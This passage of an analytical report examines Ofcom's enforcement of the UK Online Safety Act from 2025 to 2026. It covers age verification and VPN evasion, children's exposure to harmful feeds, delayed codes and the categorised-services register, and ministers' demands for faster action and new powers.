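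The success was also incomplete. In July 2026 Ofcom reported that children could "easily" use search engines to find pornography sites without age checks, according to *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into Aylo, which runs Pornhub, over its duty to keep children away from pornography.

Ofcom has also had to decide when a company's chosen method of checking ages is not good enough. TikTok estimates users' ages partly by inference from their behaviour on the app. On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was protecting children from harmful content, with particular attention to this method. It told social media companies that rely on inference to switch methods without delay or produce reliable evidence that inference is highly effective, as La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants*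 (2026) reported. TikTok said it was confident that it complied.

### Privacy, lawful speech and VPNs

At the October 2025 hearing, Viscount Colville of Culross put several objections to Dawes. He first asked whether platforms were removing more than the law required because they feared misjudging whether content was illegal. Dawes recognised the concern but did not think the Act was causing this "at this point". Many companies ban some legal content, such as hateful posts, under their own guidelines. She also suspected that some might remove too much to make a point about the Act.

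But she gave an example that weakens her case. When the age checks began, some platforms treated users whose age was unclear as children for a few weeks to comply with the new duties. The Act therefore caused some adults to lose access to content that was legal for them.

Colville asked what Ofcom could do about wrongful removals. Bunting said Ofcom was seeking data from the big platforms on posts they had wrongly acted against, and could question a company whose instructions to moderators went beyond its guidance on illegal content. Neither described a penalty for removing too much.

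Colville worried that people had to hand over personal details that might leak or be misused. Dawes replied that many methods avoid this. A service can estimate age from a live image of the user's face and learn only whether the person is over 18. It can also rely on an email check, or on a credit card it already uses for payment. Companies must follow data protection law, and Ofcom passes concerns to the Information Commissioner.

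Colville then suggested that Ofcom recommend methods that need no personal details. Dawes thought this would be too prescriptive and would make the guidance harder for companies to use. The drawback is that a company free to pick its method may pick one that collects sensitive data. Discord had reported a data protection problem to the Commissioner the week before. Dawes took the prompt report as a sign that "the system is working", which is true of the reporting but offers little reassurance to people whose data was involved.

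He also raised section 121 of the Act, which could let Ofcom require a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Dawes said the bar for requiring this was high because of free expression, and that suitable technology might not exist.

In May the MP Kit Malthouse asked Dawes whether someone could use a VPN to get round the whole Act, and she replied that a determined 17-year-old might well manage it. At the October hearing, the committee discussed research by the charity Internet Matters, which found that one in ten children aged 8 to 18 used a VPN from time to time. Bunting added that VPN use across the whole population had peaked at around 1.5 million after 25 July and was falling towards 1 million, out of 70 million people online.

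Baroness Keeley, the committee's chair, combined the two figures and arrived at 100,000 children. That calculation is wrong because the million daily VPN users were of all ages, while the one in ten were children who used a VPN at least occasionally. The number of children who did so would be several times higher. However, the children's figure dated from before the summer, so it could not show how many were evading the age checks that began in late July. Dawes said Ofcom would do its own research.

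Her main argument was that most children first come across pornography by accident. She had told MPs in May that children first saw it at 13 on average, and that one in ten had seen it by the age of nine. An age check prevents most accidents, even if some older teenagers get round it. This is a good argument for age checks on pornography, but a much weaker one for the geo-block on the suicide forum, because a person in crisis may be looking for the forum deliberately and can use a VPN to get round the block.

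Lord Knight of Weymouth pointed out that sports broadcasters already detect VPNs, and asked why Ofcom could not expect the same of risky services. Dawes answered that broadcasters run subscription services and have a commercial reason to keep foreign viewers out, and that as far as she knew no simple method worked all the time. She had more confidence in parental controls from Apple and Google. Ofcom had no power to set an age limit for VPNs, and Dawes left that question to the government.

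### What one 13-year-old sees

Social media feeds were a harder problem than pornography sites. In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation reported that users of Instagram's Teen Accounts could still see posts promoting suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and that the app suggested search terms for such material. When Baroness Fleet raised this in October, Dawes said that companies like Meta used to reply that the material made up only "0.0% or whatever" of content. She rejected that measure in favour of her test of what reaches one 13-year-old girl.

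For example, suppose a platform has 1 million teenage users who each see 200 posts a day, for a total of 200 million views. If 60,000 of those views are of posts that promote self-harm, the average share is 0.03%, which a company could honestly round to 0.0%.

If the platform spread those views evenly, each teenager would see one such post about every 17 days. But recommender systems give people more of what they have responded to. If all 60,000 views went to 1,000 teenagers, each would see 60 of these posts a day, or 30% of their feed, and the average would still be 0.03%. If another million teenagers then joined and saw none of the material, the average would halve to 0.015%, but the 1,000 would still see just as much of it.

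Dawes's test is clearly better for finding this kind of harm than looking at the average, but it is harder to apply. Ofcom needs either data on the worst-affected users or test accounts that behave like a 13-year-old, and a test account's results depend on what it likes. A single bad feed shows that the harm can happen, but not how often. Dawes seemed aware of this, since she said Ofcom still had to find out whether the campaigners' examples were one-offs or part of a wider problem.

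She warned that Ofcom would spend the autumn and winter examining whether the systems at Meta, Snap, TikTok and other companies popular with children worked. The big companies had submitted their children's risk assessments by early August, and Ofcom had given them until 30 September to explain how they were carrying out the code's measures. Bunting said Ofcom's technology teams were already assessing the algorithms of some services.

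These checks have not yet clearly reduced children's exposure to harmful content. In November 2026 Baroness Keeley cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change nine months after the duties began. Ofcom did win an important dispute that autumn, when Meta, X and TikTok challenged its demands for data on their content moderation. The companies lost because they failed to show that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

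On 6 October 2026 Ofcom also opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children, according to its *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026). Telecompaper's *Ofcom investigates Meta over Instagram Instants safety* reports that the case concerns whether Meta properly assessed Instagram Instants, a feature for posts that disappear once viewed, before launch. Meta had launched the feature in May.

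## The dispute over pace and results, October 2025 to late 2026

At the Lords hearing on 14 October 2025, Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge told Dawes that the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, had described Ofcom's implementation of the Act as "a gradualist approach that is slow and reactive". Other witnesses had told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom lacked a clear goal.

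"I do not agree; I do not think it is gradual," Dawes replied. She called the codes a step change for the industry. She conceded that some of the measures on illegal content only matched what certain companies already did, but said the grooming protections were a big shift even for the largest platforms. She also said Ofcom had been open that the first codes were only a first version. It would now "bank and build", which meant it would keep enforcing the measures it had while adding new ones, some of which came from the Molly Rose Foundation itself.

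Her answer does not really address the criticism. A gradual method can start with a large step, and banking and building is gradual almost by definition. There is a decent case for it, because users get some enforceable protection while Ofcom works on the rest, but that depends on how quickly the rest arrives. When Baroness Fleet pressed her on speed later in the hearing, Dawes was less combative. "Nothing is fast enough; I feel that quite often," she said, and she accepted that the companies would always have more money and people than Ofcom.

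### What became of the additional measures

Ofcom had proposed the next batch of measures on 30 June 2025, in *Pushing platforms to go further* (2025). They covered illegal content that goes viral, intimate images shared without consent, and the grooming of children through livestreams. They also included the crisis protocols that Dawes had promised after the Southport riots.

The most ambitious proposal concerned software that scans large amounts of content to catch illegal material before anyone sees it. Bunting told the peers that a company would have to assess whether accurate and effective tools existed, including tools it could buy, and use them if they did. His examples were suicide, self-harm, eating disorder and fraud content. Dawes called this "quite a big step" because of the risk to free expression. She said large language models had helped make such tools good enough, and that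 a couple of years earlier Ofcom could not have shown them to be effective and proportionate.

Ofcom was more cautious on livestreaming. It had considered a ban for under-18s, but Dawes said it had settled on "surgical measures" based on how offenders operate, such as switching off comments, likes, payments and screen capture on children's streams. TikTok had raised its minimum age for livestreaming to 18 in 2022, according to the BBC's *Tech firms face demands to stop illegal content going viral*, so Ofcom's proposal was less strict than the rule already in place on one of the largest platforms.

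Dawes told the committee that Ofcom aimed to finish the batch "by next summer". Within a month, Ofcom's published plan set the date as autumn 2026. Ofcom then took two measures out of the batch and decided them early. It confirmed hash matching for intimate images on 18 May 2026, as MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026) reported, and announced the crisis measure in June. Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026) also recommends that certain services give the police a dedicated channel to contact them during a crisis.

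Ofcom announced the remaining decisions on 16 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, described what survived:

- Large platforms will have to look for child sexual abuse material that nobody has previously identified, but only in content that users share publicly. This fills a gap that hash matching leaves open.
- All platforms that host users' content will have to ban adults permanently if they share such material or groom children, with exceptions for victims and others.
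- Platforms will have to keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendations.
- Ofcom dropped automatic detection of fraud. It had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images and will consult on other harms in 2027.
- It put off the limits on comments, gifts and recording in children's livestreams, because it thought the government's planned social media ban for under-16s made them unnecessary.

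The Molly Rose Foundation therefore got new limits on what platforms recommend to children, but probably not the automatic detection of suicide and self-harm content that Bunting had described. The reason for postponing the livestreaming limits is also a little weak. The government intends to switch livestreaming off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, but those who switch it back on would have none of the protections Ofcom had designed.

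If Parliament approves the measures, they will take effect in February 2027, about 20 months after Ofcom proposed them. The intimate image decision took less than 11 months, so Ofcom can evidently move faster when it takes one measure at a time. But Dawes had told the peers that she was inclined "not to do another set of codes too quickly", because enforcing the existing ones would come first.

### Kendall and the delayed register

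The government was also impatient. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, met Dawes in the autumn of 2025 and wrote to her on 27 October. In the letter, *Implementation and enforcement of the Online Safety Act*, Kendall (2025) asked Ofcom not to delay the duties of categorised services any further, and reminded Dawes that she had agreed to consider bringing some consultations forward. She also wanted an urgent account of Ofcom's work against antisemitism, and ideas for how Ofcom could charge companies fees without burdening responsible businesses.

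Dawes replied on 4 November. Judging by Kendall's response, Dawes set out Ofcom's plans for categorised services and offered to take part in a review of the fees. She proposed to tackle antisemitism by enforcing the existing codes, adding measures on hateful content and talking to platforms at times of tension. Ofcom had also restored the original timetable for the duties on terms of service.

This did not satisfy the minister, Kendall, who expressed her "deep disappointment" in a follow-up letter on 12 November, the day Ofcom published its new plan. She was most concerned about the user empowerment duties, which give people more control over what they see. She feared that a delay would hinder the protection of women and girls, and of users facing antisemitism.

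Ofcom had intended to publish the register of categorised services in summer 2025, but put it on hold because of a High Court challenge from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The foundation objected to the government's thresholds, which might put Wikipedia in Category 1, the group with the most extra duties. The court dismissed the case in August 2025, but said Wikimedia could sue again if Ofcom wrongly placed Wikipedia in that category, or if the duties made it impossible for the site to operate and ministers did nothing.

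In response, Ofcom added a stage for services to comment on its provisional decisions before it finalised the register. In a Reuters story carried by WMBD Radio, an Ofcom spokesperson blamed factors beyond the regulator's control, above all the "complex issues" the case had raised.

This explanation is only partly convincing. The case ended within weeks of the date Ofcom had planned for the register, so the litigation alone cannot account for a year's delay. Much of the delay came from Ofcom's choice to consult each service first, which was a sensible precaution because one badly judged listing could have led to another court case. Kendall did not mention that the government had written the disputed thresholds and had taken a year to put them into law after receiving Ofcom's advice.

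Ofcom published the register on 10 July 2026. Wikipedia stayed out of Category 1 but remained on a watch list, according to PPC Land's *Wikipedia escapes Category 1 status but stays on Ofcom watch list*. The extra stage may therefore have prevented a second lawsuit. But it also meant that large platforms would not face the new duties on fraudulent advertising and user empowerment until 2027, as Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Wikipedia calls for reform of UK online safety rules after Ofcom delay*.

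The table compares the dates in Ofcom's successive plans with what happened. The 2024 dates are those Dawes (2024) gave parliamentarians that October. The later ones come from Ofcom's *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025) and from the plan Ofcom published in May 2026 and updated in July. A dash means the step was already complete or the plan gave no separate date.

| Phase and step | 2023 plan | 2024 plan | 2025 plan | 2026 plan | Actual date |
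|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: final codes on illegal content | Autumn 2024 | By April 2025 | – | – | 16 December 2024 |
| One: duties enforceable | Around end of 2024 | – | – | – | 17 March 2025 |
| Two: final children's codes | Spring 2025 | By April 2025 | – | – | April 2025 |
| Two: duties enforceable | Summer 2025 | – | – | – | 25 July 2025 |
| Three: register of categorised services | End of 2024 | Summer 2025 | Around July 2026 | Around July 2026 | 10 July 2026 |
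| Three: consultation on extra duties | Around early 2025 | By early 2026 | Around July 2026 | Around July 2026 | 10 July 2026 |
| Three: final decisions on extra duties | Around end of 2025 | – | By mid-2027 | By mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| Three: first transparency reports | – | Around end of 2025 | By summer 2027 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Additional safety measures: final decisions | – | – | By autumn 2026 | By autumn 2026 | May, June and November 2026 |

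Ofcom has a respectable record on the core duties. The rules on illegal content started about three months late, and the children's rules started on time. But phase three is about 18 months behind the original plan. The delay to the transparency reports may damage Dawes's case most, because people have had to argue over results without the public evidence she had promised.

### From reluctance to requests for new powers

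In October 2025, Baroness Owen asked whether the Act could keep up with AI chatbots. Dawes said the Act was technology-neutral. If a company that Ofcom already regulates adds a chatbot to its service, the Act can apply whether a person or a machine writes the messages. Ofcom also regulated ChatGPT as a search service. But Dawes acknowledged that some standalone chatbots might fall outside the Act, because users do not encounter one another's content on them. The 2026 register did not close this gap. Its extra duties apply to ChatGPT's search function but not to the underlying chatbot, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*.

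Dawes expected Parliament to amend the Act eventually, and said Ofcom would tell the government where it lacked the tools to act. But when Lord Knight asked whether Ofcom would publish its recommendations, she said, "We are quite reluctant to do that, especially right now". She thought the government and Parliament should decide on changes, and worried that companies would use talk of future laws to distract from the existing one.

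The worry was reasonable. After the government announced new restrictions in 2026, Ofcom's online safety director wrote to companies to remind them that their current obligations had not changed (Griffiths (2026), in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*). But Dawes's position also meant that Parliament and the public could not see Ofcom's list of where the Act was failing, although Ofcom knew more about this than anyone.

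By March 2026 Dawes was more willing to support new law in public. Ofcom was by then investigating X over reports that people had used its AI system, Grok, to alter images of adults and children without their consent. In *Remarks by Melanie Dawes, Ofcom Chief Executive, at the NSPCC*, Dawes (2026) said that Ofcom "strongly" supported the government's work on AI harms and on strengthening the law, and would back further laws "if Parliament pursues them". She made no proposals of her own.

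The speech also marked a change in how Ofcom dealt with the largest companies. Dawes said their public actions did not match their private promises. She gave Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube until 30 April to explain how they would enforce their minimum ages, stop strangers contacting children, make their algorithms safe, and assess new products before launch. She urged them to publish their answers.

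Public pressure apparently achieved some of what months of confidential supervision had not. Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures* reported that Snap, Meta and Roblox had promised further protections against grooming, and that Snap had committed to all the grooming measures in Ofcom's codes. This is a real improvement for children on Snapchat, but those measures had been in force since March 2025, more than a year before Snap's commitment.

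On 15 June 2026, Kendall (2026) announced in *June progress statement* that social media companies would no longer be allowed to offer their services to under-16s. The government would also ban livestreaming and contact from strangers for that age group, including in online games, and stop AI chatbots offering sexually explicit content to under-18s. Dawes had warned in December 2024 that calls for a ban would grow if companies did not change. Kendall also asked Ofcom for a public update on enforcement, and said she had asked Sir Ian Cheshire, its new chair, to review urgently whether Ofcom had the right capabilities.

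Dawes (2026) replied the same day, saying that Ofcom was ready to help. She promised an assessment of age checks at 16 by the end of October and a new plan as soon as the regulations went before Parliament. She did not comment on the merits of the ban.

Checking that a user is at least 16 is likely to be harder than checking that they are at least 18. Dawes had recommended credit cards to the peers as one method, but 16- and 17-year-olds cannot use it because only adults can have a credit card. Many 16-year-olds also have no driving licence or passport, and Kendall asked Ofcom to avoid shutting out people who are old enough but lack these documents.

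Ministers soon began to criticise Ofcom more openly. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said there was "a problem" with its ability to enforce the rules (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*). The ban was due to start the following March.

A week later, Ofcom did what Dawes had been reluctant to do a year before. At the Lords committee's request, Griffiths set out in public how Parliament could strengthen business disruption measures. His letter of 6 October contained these suggestions:

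1. Let Ofcom seek an order against a site that has stopped breaking the rules but could easily start again, for instance by lifting a geo-block.
2. Let it seek an order when a company has simply failed to pay a fine.
3. Allow interim orders in urgent cases where Ofcom has grounds to suspect a breach. At present it must show that a breach is likely, which takes nearly as much evidence as a full order.
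4. Make clear that one order can extend to copies of a blocked site without a new application.
5. Consider a power for Ofcom itself to require urgent temporary action, with safeguards.

The first two proposals respond to cases Ofcom had struggled with, including the suicide forum and the unpaid fines. The third and fifth are riskier. A court could cut off a lawful site on a suspicion that later proved wrong, and under the fifth Ofcom could act without a court. Griffiths acknowledged the need for limits but did not say what they should be.

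Dawes and Cheshire appeared together before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October 2026, where Dawes conceded that Ofcom might never recover some of its overseas fines. Cheshire said that when Ofcom reached the limits of the Act, it should ask what else it could do, which might include asking the government for more powers. He was also more receptive to complaints about pace than Dawes had been a year earlier. He had heard that Ofcom was slow and legalistic, and he thought it needed partly to communicate better but ultimately to perform better.

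Cheshire was careful not to promise too much from the ban. He told the MPs that more than 80% of 11- to 16-year-olds use social media, although the platforms set a minimum age of 13. He expected change to come in waves and wanted Ofcom to publish measures of its progress.

### Whether children see less harmful content

Dawes had already proposed such a test in October 2025, when she told the peers that the most important question was probably whether adults and children were having a better life online. She said Ofcom would help answer it with its surveys, which it had expanded a few years earlier. In her NSPCC speech she described Ofcom's research on children's experiences as "a crucial test of whether the industry is really becoming safer".

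In 2026, nine months after the children's duties began, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content. At the Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November, Baroness Keeley put this finding to four people who had helped shape the Act and asked whether the law needed fundamental reform.

The nine-month mark fell in late April 2026, too early for the comparison to show any effect from the promises Snap, Meta and Roblox made that spring or from the investigations of TikTok and Meta. There may also have been an improvement too small for the research to detect, despite the finding of "no significant change". But companies had known for well over a year what Ofcom would expect of them, and parents could reasonably have hoped for some visible difference by then.

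Sir Jeremy Wright, who was culture secretary when the government first proposed the law in 2019, offered another explanation, that exposure could stay level even though the Act is working if online harms are multiplying. This is possible, but comparing exposure before and after the duties began cannot confirm it, because nobody knows what children would have seen without the Act. Wright defended the Act's structure and said it allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take.

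Lorna Woods, the law professor whose work on a duty of care helped to inspire the Act, was more sympathetic. She observed that Ofcom had concentrated on what the Act names explicitly, such as taking down illegal content and checking ages, though she had expected it to go further without being told to. She opposed starting again with a new law because companies would have less reason to comply with the present one, and she thought enforcement had barely begun. As an adviser to the network that criticised the first codes, she is not neutral about them, but her observation fits their contents.

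Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Bill, accused Ofcom of misreading section 10 of the Act when it told the Lords committee that companies have no general obligation to look for illegal content. He said Parliament had intended companies to search for it and not just wait for complaints. He contrasted the Act with Canada's new online safety bill, which expressly rules out such an obligation.

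A later Canadian bill is little evidence of what the UK Parliament meant in 2023. Collins's better argument is that section 10 requires proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content. A large platform probably could not do that by waiting for reports. But even if he is right, the safe harbour still protects a company that follows Ofcom's codes, so his reading would change little unless Ofcom also added more detection measures to the codes. Thirteen days after the hearing, Ofcom did so for child sexual abuse material but left most other illegal content for another consultation.
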